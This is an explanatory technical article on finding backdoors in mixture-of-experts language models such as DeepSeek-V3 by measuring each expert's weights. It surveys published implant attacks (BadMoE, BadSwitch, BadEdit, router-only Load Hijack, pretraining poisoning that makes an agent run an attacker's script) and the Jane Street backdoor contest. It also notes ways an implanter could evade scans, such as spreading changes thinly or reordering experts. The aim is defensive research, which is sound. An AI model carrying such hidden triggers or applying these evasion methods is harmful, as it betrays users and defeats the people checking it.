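# Per-expert weight forensics in mixture-of-experts checkpoints

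## Mixture-of-experts models and the problem of hidden behavior in their weights

Per-expert weight forensics is a way of searching a large language model for hidden behavior by measuring its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, without running it. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which keep most of their weights in thousands of separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few for any one piece of text. An investigator measures each expert and looks for any that differ unusually from the rest. The method works only where a developer lets people download the weights. Most large downloadable models are now mixture-of-experts models.

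DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a good worked example. It is two years old, but its dimensions are public and it can be compared with closely related models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) counted six DeepSeek models with the same architecture by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3 is also the model in which the trading firm Jane Street hid behaviors for a public contest in 2026.

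### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers as a vector, which is a list of numbers (7,168 in DeepSeek-V3). In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector on its own. A dense model has one big feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small ones side by side, plus a router that picks a few of them for each token.

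The router is a small matrix with one row per expert. Write $x$ for the token's vector and $e_i$ for the row that belongs to expert $i$. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each expert gets the score

$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(e_i \cdot x),$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is high when the token's vector points the same way as the expert's row. The layer keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores ($K$ is 8 here) and ignores the others for this token. It then divides the kept scores by their sum, which gives weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, and computes

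$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i \, E_i(x).$$

The first term is the output of the shared expert, which runs for every token. The layer adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the result on. When the router chooses the top eight experts, it first adds a bias to each expert's score. DeepSeek adjusted these biases during training to keep the experts about equally busy. The biases affect which experts run but not how heavily each one's output counts.

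Other models vary this design. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common router that uses a softmax instead of the sigmoid, so raising one score lowers the others. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts per layer, runs eight of them, and has no shared expert (*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Each expert consists of three matrices, the gate, the up and the down matrix:

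$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

The gate and up matrices each turn the 7,168 numbers of $x$ into 2,048 numbers. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The down matrix turns the 2,048 products back into 7,168 numbers. Each of the 2,048 middle positions is a neuron, with one row of the gate matrix, the matching row of the up matrix and the matching column of the down matrix. Roughly, the two rows determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the column determines what it adds to the output.

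| DeepSeek-V3 | |
|---|---|
| Layers | 61, of which the first 3 are dense and 58 are mixture-of-experts |
| Experts per mixture-of-experts layer | 256 routed (8 run per token) and 1 shared |
| Gate and up matrices of one expert | 2,048 by 7,168 each |
| Down matrix of one expert | 7,168 by 2,048 |
| Weights in one expert | 44,040,192 |
| Router of one layer | 256 by 7,168 |
| Weights in the whole model | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token |

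*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) lists the same shapes, with the rows and columns of the expert matrices swapped, and counts 11.3 billion expert weights in each of the 58 layers. Multiplying across the layers gives 14,848 routed experts and about 656 billion expert weights, or 98% of the model. A single expert holds about 1/15,000 of the model's weights. DeepSeek puts the downloadable files at 685 billion weights, slightly more than the model itself, because they include a 14-billion-weight module for predicting several tokens at once. A full scan of the files would have to include this module.

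### Backdoors, and why prompting misses them

A backdoor is hidden behavior (the payload) that appears only when a particular input (the trigger) is present. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built a simple one into a small model that writes code. When the prompt contained a secret phrase, the model wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address, for example billing.northwind.invalid instead of the requested billing.northwind.test. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares such a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction and notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

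Testing for a backdoor is hard because the tester has to guess the trigger chosen by whoever implanted it. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. A tester who tried a million a second would need nearly 70 years to try them all. The model may also behave normally on ordinary prompts. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered a tiny fraction of the weights of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. On eight reference prompts, the altered model ranked the same next token first as the original at every position he checked.

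Jane Street's contest is the best public evidence of how well people can find backdoors in a large model. The firm offered three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3 and a small warm-up model. Of about 100 entrants, around 15 found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two. The trigger for the first large model was an opening position in the Game of Life, a grid puzzle in which cells live or die by fixed rules. When given the position, drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next one. A safety test is very unlikely to include this trigger by chance.

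Prompting also produced convincing answers that were wrong. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, logged more than 5,000 probes and announced triggers for all three models, including the date "October 2025" and the name "Edward Earth". The firm's published results showed that all three answers were wrong, and Kruger attributed the odd behavior to the models' ordinary tendency to play along. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a similar behavior that was not the backdoor. The first model wrote insecure password checks when the system prompt contained the line "Current year: 2025.", but not when the year was changed to 2026.

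One entrant did find the Game of Life through the weights. According to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, weeks of prompting and reading the model's internal activity produced no useful results. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from the first model's, and fragments like "O" and ".O" stood out in the difference.

Prompting can still reveal backdoors, because they can fire on inputs other than the exact trigger. The warm-up trigger was supposed to be the first 15 digits of pi, but it often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. In Bulut's experiments, a language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when given a summary of the weight changes, and 46 when given a comparison of outputs on six ordinary tasks, which takes little compute to produce. The case for inspecting weights is therefore that it might catch backdoors that tests miss,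 though nobody has shown that it catches more of them.

### Three suspects

It matters a great deal who the implanter might be, since that decides what an investigator can compare the suspect model with.

The simplest suspect is a stranger who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads the result under a plausible name. Wang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which a model that gave false answers was uploaded to a public hub and looked just like the real one. Investigators can detect this kind of tampering with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. If the copy's hash matches the one that the original publisher posted, the copy is unaltered. If it doesn't match, the investigator can download the original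 and see exactly what changed.

Bulut studies the case where a supplier fine-tunes a known model for a customer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hash cannot match the original's. The customer still has the original and can subtract its weights, but the difference includes both the changes they ordered and anything the supplier secretly added. The supplier may also be innocent, if someone else poisoned the training data.

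Digital signatures and hashes cannot detect a backdoor inserted by the original publisher. A signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved a file, and a hash proves that the file has not changed since. If the backdoor was there from the start, the signature is valid and the hash matches. Tanveer describes this as a gap between authenticating where a checkpoint (the released files that hold a model's weights) came from and establishing how it behaves.

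*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* provides correct hashes for seven models, one of which carries a live trigger that the organizers have not disclosed. Anyone can use the hash to confirm that their download of that model is authentic, so a matching hash does not rule out a backdoor.

A publisher could also ship a backdoor without knowing it. AISLE cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to install one. Intent can also be hard to infer from a model's behavior. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* tested how often DeepSeek-R1, a sibling of V3, writes insecure code when the prompt contains political terms. A link between such terms and insecure code could be deliberate or a side effect of ordinary training.

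In this case, there is no clean original to subtract from the model's weights. The publisher may have released a base checkpoint, which is the model after its first and longest phase of training, alongside the instruction-tuned one that people use. But a backdoor inserted during that phase is in both checkpoints, so subtracting one from the other may remove most of the evidence. The remaining option is to compare the model's parts with one another.

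### Norms, singular values and deltas

Examining weights without running text through the suspect model is static analysis. Its appeal, as Bulut argues, is that the weights encode the backdoor whether or not the trigger is present. The basic tools are a few quantities from linear algebra, and matrices of two rows and two columns are enough to show them. Take an invented base matrix and two fine-tuned versions of it:

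$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 0 \\ 0 & 40 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 31 & 2 \\ 2 & 44 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 33 & 0 \\ 0 & 44 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A delta is what remains after subtracting the weights of one checkpoint from the matching weights of another:

$$D_1 = W_1 - W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D_2 = W_2 - W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

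The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the base matrix this is $\sqrt{900 + 1600} = 50$. For $D_1$ it is $\sqrt{1+4+4+16} = 5$, and for $D_2$ it is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. By this measure, the two rounds of fine-tuning changed the matrix by the same amount, a tenth of its size.

Singular values distinguish $D_1$ from $D_2$. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any direction, the next is the greatest factor among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. $D_1$ maps (1, 2) to (5, 10), which is five times as long, and maps (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2), to (0, 0), so its singular values are 5 and 0. The singular values of $D_2$ are 4 and 3. In both cases their squares add up to 25, the square of the norm. The squares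 add up to the squared norm for every matrix, so the list of singular values, called the spectrum, shows how that total is divided among directions.

$D_1$ responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. A narrow rule of the form "if this appears, do that" could plausibly produce a change like this. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found something close to it in Jane Street's large models, where a single singular value held 60 to 83% of the squared norm of the change in one kind of attention matrix. But some popular fine-tuning methods can only make changes with few directions, whatever their purpose, so this pattern doesn't prove that a model has such a rule. Each of an expert's matrices has 2,048 singular values, while the example matrices here have two.

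### The idea under test

If an implanter confines a backdoor to a few experts, those experts should differ from the others, which have the same shape and went through the same training. Each expert has 255 such siblings in its layer and thousands across the model. An investigator could use them as a control group and would not need a clean original model for comparison.

Measuring each expert separately can reveal a change that a total over the whole model would hide. Suppose all 14,848 routed experts have the same norm and an implant makes one expert's norm 10% larger. The norm of all of them together rises by about 0.0007%, too little to notice, but the altered expert's norm is 10% larger than any other expert's. Whether that is conspicuous depends on how much clean experts differ from one another. A 10% difference is easy to see if their norms usually agree to within 1%, but not if they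 routinely differ by 20%.

There is some reason to think implanters would work this way, since Wang and colleagues planted backdoors by altering two experts in one layer along with the attention weights. Jane Street's three large models are a counterexample, because every change was in the attention matrices. In the second model, Kruger counted 485 altered tensors (stored blocks of numbers, usually matrices) out of 90,427. The experts in all three models were unchanged from DeepSeek's originals, so a scan of the experts alone would have missed the changes.

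That contest is also the closest thing to a full-size test of the idea. Nobody appears to have published a per-expert scan of a frontier-size model with known implants in its experts, so the evidence for how well such a scan would work comes from smaller models, dense models and arithmetic.

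## Which weights a known implant changes

Scanning the weights for an implant requires an expected signature, which describes roughly which weights the implant would change and by how much. The several published methods for putting backdoors into mixture-of-experts models change very different sets of weights. One alters two experts in the entire model, another alters every expert in a layer, and some don't change the experts at all.

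Two measurements recur in this work. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the implanter wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. An implanter wants both to be high. A drop in clean accuracy could reveal the implant before anyone looks at the weights.

### Two experts in one layer

BadMoE, the attack by Wang and colleagues, changes weights in the pattern that best suits a per-expert scan. The attacker picks one layer and two experts in it that the router seldom chooses for a particular task, such as sorting news stories by topic. They find a short trigger that the router already tends to send to those experts, then train the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears. The training changes the two experts and the attention modules but leaves the router and all other experts unchanged.

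Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix instead of adjusting every entry freely. This limits each change to a few directions.

They tested the attack on Mixtral (47 billion weights, 8 experts per layer), OLMoE (7 billion, 64 per layer) and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller relative of DeepSeek-V3 with 64 routed experts per layer and two shared ones. Across all layers, the implant changes 2 of 256 experts in Mixtral, 2 of 1,024 in OLMoE and 2 of 1,728 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger. The results below are percentages averaged over three training runs, with attack success first and clean accuracy second. The last two tasks require free text, so they have no clean accuracy.

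| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, positive or negative | 99.8 / 97.8 | 99.8 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 97.9 |
| Long film reviews, positive or negative | 98.3 / 96.7 | 99.6 / 96.0 | 99.9 / 97.0 |
| Topics of news stories | 99.6 / 92.5 | 100.0 / 92.8 | 99.2 / 92.9 |
| Emotions in tweets | 61.6 / 85.6 | 76.3 / 85.5 | 92.6 / 85.9 |
| Insulting the user | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
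| Refusing a request | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

Clean accuracy was never more than 0.7 points below that of a model fine-tuned the same way without the poisoned examples. The attack worked least well on the tweets, where its success rate on Mixtral also varied a lot between runs. All of these payloads are simple, either a fixed label or a fixed kind of sentence, so the results are little evidence of how well two experts could hold a more complex one.

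The two altered experts are necessary for the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues put the original weights back into just those two, attack success on the insult task fell from at least 98% to 0 out of 200 in all three models. Doing the same to two other experts changed nothing. When they forced ordinary inputs through the altered experts, the payload never appeared, so those experts are not sufficient on their own. Presumably the trigger also has to change the vector that reaches them.

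A scan of only the rarely used experts could miss an implant. Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on randomly chosen experts and on heavily used ones. On news topics, attacks on heavily used experts succeeded 100% of the time in Mixtral and 97% in OLMoE. The choice of expert mattered more for the insult payload, where the success rate in Mixtral was 84.5% with heavily used experts and 97.8% with little-used ones. An expert's usage also depends on the task. In one test, an altered OLMoE expert ranked 55th of 64 in usage on the task under attack but first on summarizing dialogues, where it ran for 72% of tokens. The attack still worked on 499 of 500 triggered inputs, and the summaries were no worse.

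Someone who can't find the altered experts might try to remove them by deleting all the little-used ones. Wang and colleagues also tested this, removing every expert that ran for less than 25% of tokens in Mixtral, or less than 12.5% in OLMoE. Attack success fell to zero, but the models performed much worse. Mixtral's accuracy at classifying Amazon products dropped from 75% to 46%, and OLMoE's score for summarizing dialogues dropped from 31.6 to 5.9.

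The deletion thresholds explain much of the damage. The deletion removed every expert in every layer that ran less often than average, which is 25% of tokens in Mixtral (two of eight experts per token) and 12.5% in OLMoE (8 of 64). A gentler version blocked only the two least-used experts in each Mixtral layer, or eight in OLMoE, and sent their tokens to other experts. It cut attack success to 18% in Mixtral and 0.5% in OLMoE, though Mixtral's product accuracy still fell to 56%. Silencing only the two altered experts also reduced success on the insult task to zero, so a scan that could identify them might avoid most of this damage.

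On Mixtral, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how far their weights had moved from the original checkpoint. The two altered experts ranked highest, as expected, since no others had changed. A more useful comparison was with harmless training of the same parts of the model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The median ratio between the two sizes of change was 1.001, and the implant made the larger change in only three of six settings. The size of the change therefore shows where someone trained the model, but not whether they meant harm.

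### A group of experts in every layer

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, presented BadSwitch, an attack that selects the experts in each layer that react most differently to triggered and ordinary inputs during training. It selects 3 of 8 experts per layer in Google's Switch Transformer, 12 of 60 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 18 of 64 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, or 486 of that last model's 1,728 routed experts. In the final round of training, triggered inputs can go only to the selected experts, while ordinary inputs can go to any. The other experts therefore probably change too, but not in response to the trigger. Half of the training examples were poisoned, fifty times the share in BadMoE.

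In their own setting, Zhao and colleagues report attack success rates of 90 to 100% on classifying film reviews and news stories, and 53 to 100% on generating text. They describe accuracy on clean inputs as the highest among the attacks they compared, but DeepSeek-MoE-16B sorted only 54% of news stories correctly with the implant, compared with 64% without it.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they ran BadSwitch as a rival to their own attack. Across three models and six tasks, its success rate never exceeded 16%, and all but one of the 18 figures were below 10%. They attribute this to BadSwitch's reliance on a special routing rule while the model is in use, which requires the software running the model to detect the trigger and confine the input to the chosen experts. A victim who downloads a checkpoint normally runs it with standard software, which has no such rule.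 Without it, the model's own router did not reliably send triggered inputs to the experts that had learned the payload.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, but one of Zhao and colleagues' own experiments complicates it.

Attack success was still 87% when the group included all eight of Switch Transformer's experts, which removes the restriction, compared with 90% for a group of three. A backdoor can evidently work when it is both trained and run under ordinary routing. The failure probably comes from training with the restriction and then running without it. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the attack to models its inventors had not used, which may have weakened it, but success was just as low on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which both teams tested.

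BadSwitch would be difficult to detect with a weight scan. The altered group contains 20 to 38% of a layer's experts, so they would not stand out as a small set of outliers against a clean majority. However, part of the implant is in the software, where someone reading the code could find it.

### Every expert in one layer

*BadEdit* (2024) introduced an attack that writes a backdoor into a dense model's feed-forward weights with a low-rank edit. Wang and colleagues adapted it to mixture-of-experts models by editing the down matrix of every routed expert in one layer, and they left the router unchanged.

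The backdoor worked on Mixtral but severely damaged the model's normal performance. The attack succeeded 92 to 100% of the time across the four classification tasks, but clean accuracy fell to 52% on short film reviews, where chance is 50%, and to 32% on news stories sorted into four topics. OLMoE had similar losses on three of the four tasks. DeepSeek-MoE-16B kept nearly all of its accuracy, but the attack mostly failed on it, succeeding 28 to 58% of the time.

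Zhao and colleagues also tried BadEdit on DeepSeek-MoE-16B and found the reverse. Attack success on news stories was 100%, but clean accuracy fell from 64% to 30%. The outcome depends on how one adapts the edit. Neither group got a backdoor that was both reliable and hard to notice on this model's classification tasks.

Comparing the experts within a layer could miss an edit like this, because all of them have been edited. An investigator would need to compare the layer with neighboring layers. In most cases where the attack succeeded, though, ordinary accuracy tests would have revealed the problem first.

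### No experts at all

An implant can also change only the router. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Load Hijack that slows the model down. Operators usually spread a large model's experts over several GPUs. When the trigger appears, the altered routers send 92 to 96% of token assignments to a few experts that share one GPU, and the other GPUs have to wait for it. On a live Mixtral server, the delay before the first token rose by 43% among the slowest requests, and total output fell by 14%. The attack also worked on OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, and it changed no experts in any of the three models.

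A scan can include the routers with almost no extra computation. In DeepSeek-V3, they hold about 106 million weights, or 0.016% of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe BadMoE as also poisoning the router, but Wang and colleagues keep the router frozen in the latest version of their paper, so a clean router does not rule out BadMoE.

Backdoors can also change the attention weights, as in Jane Street's three large models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that training those backdoors took 20,000 hours of processor time. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied attention changes in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that people share separately from the model. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers computed from its singular values and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier separated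 poisoned from harmless adapters with 100% accuracy on ones it had not seen before.

That is encouraging for weight inspection in general, but the models were dense and had only two to three billion weights. The classifier was also trained on known poisoned adapters, and an investigator with an unfamiliar frontier model would have no such examples.

### Poisoned training data

Many backdoors don't target particular experts. An implanter can mix triggered examples into an ordinary fine-tuning set and let training determine which weights change. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by training all the experts instead of two, using a fixed two-word trigger. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on Mixtral and 100% on OLMoE, compared with 96% and 95% when they used the same trigger and trained two experts. An implanter therefore doesn't need to concentrate a backdoor in a few experts,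 and a careful one could deliberately avoid doing so.

Spreading an implant over more experts makes the change to each one smaller. Suppose an implant in DeepSeek-V3 needs a fixed total change, measured as the sum of the squared entries of the delta. If all 14,848 routed experts share it equally, the norm of each expert's share is about 86 times smaller than if two experts shared it equally. That share is added to whatever change the legitimate fine-tuning made. Real training would not be this even. An expert learns only from tokens that the router sends to it, so examples with the same trigger might change some experts more than others. This is an inference from how the models work, and it would need to be measured on a model with a known implant.

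Poisoning during pretraining, the phase that produces the base checkpoint, is even harder to find by subtraction. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three dense models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. The finished models were agents that run commands on a user's computer. When a request included a file path containing "anthropic", the backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

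Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. A rarer trigger, a string of unusual punctuation in the text the agent reads, succeeded on only 10.5% with the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and their scores on general benchmarks right after pretraining were within a point of a clean model's.

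For a scan, the most important finding is when the attack started working. It rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the format in which users talk to an agent. It started working after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was then 92.0%, and two further rounds of clean training barely changed it. Someone who tested only the base checkpoint could therefore conclude that it was harmless, and testing both checkpoints could lead them to blame the fine-tuning, which was clean.

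The later data did not contain the link between trigger and payload, so that link must already have been in the base checkpoint. A delta would therefore show mainly the effects of clean training. Hu and colleagues did not examine the weights, and dense models have no experts to compare, so we do not know where such a backdoor would be stored in a mixture-of-experts model.

### What a delta could show

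In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two altered experts were easy to spot because the frozen ones had a delta of exactly zero. The publisher's ordinary training may change every expert between a base checkpoint and its instruction-tuned successor. An analyst would then have to distinguish the implant from those changes, even if a later tamperer had altered only two experts.

The implants that target experts were also made in models far smaller than frontier releases. Mixtral, the largest of them, has about a fourteenth of DeepSeek-V3's weights and far fewer experts per layer. Tanveer tested sparse weight edits on 18 checkpoints, the largest with 31.3 billion weights. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested whether BadMoE scales beyond their three models. Two experts make up a much smaller part of a frontier model, so an implanter might need to alter more experts or alter them more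 strongly, and either would change what to look for in a scan.

| Implant | Experts touched | Other tensors touched | Could a delta between base and instruction-tuned checkpoints show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Two in one layer | Attention | Yes, if the two experts moved differently from the rest |
| BadSwitch | A chosen 20 to 38% in every layer, and probably the others to some extent | Attention | Perhaps, as a broad pattern across layers; the routing rule is in the software |
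| BadEdit on experts | The down matrix of every routed expert in one layer | None | Yes, by comparing layers; comparing siblings could miss it |
| Load Hijack | None | Routers | Only in the routers |
| Jane Street's three large models | None | Attention | Only in the attention matrices |
| Poisoned fine-tuning of all weights | Potentially all, each by a little | Potentially all | The delta contains it, mixed with ordinary training |
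| Poisoned pretraining | Unknown, since the tests used dense models | Potentially all | Probably not, because the trace is in both checkpoints |

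## Preparing the checkpoints so that experts can be compared

An investigator computes a delta by subtracting a reference checkpoint from the one being examined, and any backdoor that is in both will mostly cancel out. The investigator therefore chooses the reference first, then reads the weights, converts them to ordinary numbers and lines up each expert with its counterpart.

### Choosing a reference

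The publisher's base checkpoint is the usual first choice for comparison. The delta from it includes both any backdoor added after pretraining and all the legitimate fine-tuning, which can be extensive. Mistral, for example, gave Mistral Large 4 about three more weeks of reinforcement learning between its public preview and the release of its weights in October 2026.

An earlier release from the same family may give a smaller delta. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection contains a base checkpoint, an instruction-tuned checkpoint, an updated instruction-tuned checkpoint labeled 0905, and a reasoning model. Subtracting the first instruction-tuned checkpoint from the updated one isolates the changes made in the update, provided that Moonshot trained the second from the first. If Moonshot started again from the base, the delta mixes two separate rounds of training. Either way, a backdoor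 that was already in the first release won't show up in the delta.

Comparing a checkpoint with an archived copy of the same release shows only whether someone has replaced the files since the copy was made. There may be an innocent reason for the replacement. For example, Mistral updated the 4-bit weights of Mistral Large 3 under the same name on September 9, 2026, after recalibrating them. An investigator should therefore record the date and hash of every file. Tanveer points out that a hash is useful as proof of origin only if the investigator can trust its source. A hash posted alongside a tampered file may have been computed from that file.

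Publishers differ in whether they release a base checkpoint, and a base and its finished model may use different number formats.

| Release | Public base checkpoint? | Format of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash | Yes, in FP8 | Experts in FP4, most other weights in FP8 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes, in FP8 | FP8 for the instruction-tuned model |
| Kimi K3 | None apparent | MXFP4 |
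| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Not as of mid-2025 | 16-bit, with an FP8 version |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | FP8, with a 16-bit version |
| Mistral Large 4 | None apparent | FP8 and NVFP4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None apparent | MXFP4 |

The entry for Qwen3 comes from a remark in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* explaining why Moonshot compared its model with an older Qwen. The newsletter Interconnects reports that some sizes of the later Qwen3.5 do have base models. For other releases, such as GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo, an investigator would have to check the publisher's list of files.

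DeepSeek stores the experts of the finished DeepSeek-V4 model in FP4, a 4-bit format, but stores those of its base checkpoints in FP8. This makes the two awkward to compare in a per-expert scan, because the scan measures those expert weights.

Without a trusted reference, Tanveer's scanner skips its weight comparison, but a per-expert scan can still compare experts in the same layer. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral Large 4 has 128 routed experts and one shared expert, so each routed expert can be compared with 127 others in its layer.

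### Reading one expert at a time

Large releases usually come as safetensors files. Each file begins with a header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor in it. The whole model is far too big for an ordinary computer's memory, but a program can use the header to read one tensor without loading the rest. One public copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. A single DeepSeek-V3 expert takes up only 44 megabytes in FP8, or 176 megabytes after conversion to 32-bit numbers.

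The names can mislead. In DeepSeek-V3's files, a tensor whose name ends in "mlp.gate.weight" is the router, while "gate_proj" marks an expert's gate matrix.

Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, fuse all the experts of a layer into one tensor, whose first index selects the expert. In gpt-oss, the gate and up matrices also share a tensor, with their rows alternating. Other models put all the gate rows before the up rows. Splitting the tensor the wrong way produces two matrices of the right shape, each half gate and half up, and raises no error. The model's published code shows which layout it uses.

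Fused tensors have to be split by expert before any measurement, because the norm of a fused tensor would hide a change in one expert, as would a total over the whole model.

### Undoing the quantization

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them. The formats in the table do this in blocks, each with its own scale. The model multiplies each stored value by its block's scale to get the actual weight.

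| Format | Weights per scale | Possible values before scaling | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-scaled FP8, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 16,384 (a 128 by 128 block) | Eight evenly spaced values from each power of two to the next | About 6% of the weight |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative | 20% between 1 and 6, more for smaller weights |
| INT4 | Varies | Whole numbers from −8 or −7 to 7 | Half a step, whatever the size of the weight |
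| bfloat16 | No scale | 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two to the next | About 0.4% of the weight |

NVFP4 uses the same eight magnitudes as MXFP4 but has smaller blocks, of 16 weights, and more precise scales.

Undoing the quantization means multiplying each stored value by its block's scale. Quantization normally stretches each block's values to fill the available range, so without the scales, experts whose weights differ greatly in magnitude would look about equally large.

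The multiplication recovers the weights that the model uses, but not the publisher's weights from before rounding. Natively 4-bit models may have no higher-precision version. When users on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, asked for the 16-bit weights of Kimi K3, others replied that the model was natively MXFP4.

Rounding has little effect on an expert's norm. If the rounding errors in FP8 behave like random noise, their norm is about 2.5% of the weight matrix's norm, but they increase the matrix's norm by only about 0.03% because they are nearly orthogonal to the weights.

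Deltas are much more sensitive. Take weights slightly above 1, with a scale of 1. The nearest FP8 values are 1 and 1.125, and the boundary between them is at 1.0625. Suppose training adds 0.01 to every weight:

- A weight that goes from 1.03 to 1.04 rounds to 1 both times, so the change disappears.
- A weight that goes from 1.06 to 1.07 crosses the boundary, so a change of 0.01 turns into one of 0.125.

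If the weights are evenly spread, 8% of them cross a rounding boundary. The root-mean-square change in the files is then $0.125 \times \sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.035$, three and a half times the true change. If training had added 0.02 to the weights of a second expert, its measured change would be 0.05. This is only 1.4 times the first expert's measured change, although the true change is twice as large. Rounding therefore makes small deltas look larger and more alike than they are.

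Changes to the scales can create a delta in weights that nobody edited. Suppose someone makes the largest weight in a block 1% larger and then quantizes the model again. The block's scale rises by 1%, so each of the other 16,383 weights either comes out 1% larger or drops to a lower stored value. An investigator could mistake this for a small edit to the whole block.

The best remedy is to compare two 16-bit checkpoints. Mistral provides one for Mistral Large 3, for example. But the weights in a 16-bit checkpoint may have been converted from FP8 to bfloat16, which can be checked by counting the distinct values in a block. FP8 allows at most 253, so a block of 16,384 weights with no more than that almost certainly passed through FP8.

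When only the formats in the table are available, the investigator can round the finer checkpoint to the coarser format, using the same block size and rule for choosing scales, and then subtract. For DeepSeek-V4, this would mean rounding the base model's experts to FP4. Weights that training did not change should then mostly cancel, if the investigator has used the correct scaling rule.

Skipping this step would leave FP4 rounding noise of about 10% of an expert's norm, by the same rough arithmetic. An expert that training changed by 3% would show a delta of $\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 10.4\%$, compared with 10% for one that training did not change. A large implant could still stand out, but a modest one might not.

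Rounding can also damage the backdoor. Tanveer rounded backdoored models to INT4 and converted them back, using one scale for each whole tensor. Before rounding, three of the models had produced their exact payload, but none of the INT4 results he recorded contained it. The block formats round more finely, so a backdoor has a better chance of surviving them, and an implanter could train one to survive. Because a 16-bit checkpoint and its 4-bit copy may behave differently, the investigator should scan the files that people will run.

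### Lining up the experts

Subtraction makes sense only if expert 17 in one checkpoint corresponds to expert 17 in the other. It normally does, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder experts. But conversion software might reorder them, and an implanter could do so on purpose. The reordering would not show in the model's behavior, because it is one of several kinds of change to the weights that leave the output exactly the same.

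The simplest change that preserves a layer's output is to reorder its experts. The layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, so their order does not matter. If each expert's router row and bias move with it, the same experts run with the same weights as before. DeepSeek-V3 divides each layer's experts into eight groups of 32 and uses at most four groups per token, so a reordering must also keep each group together.

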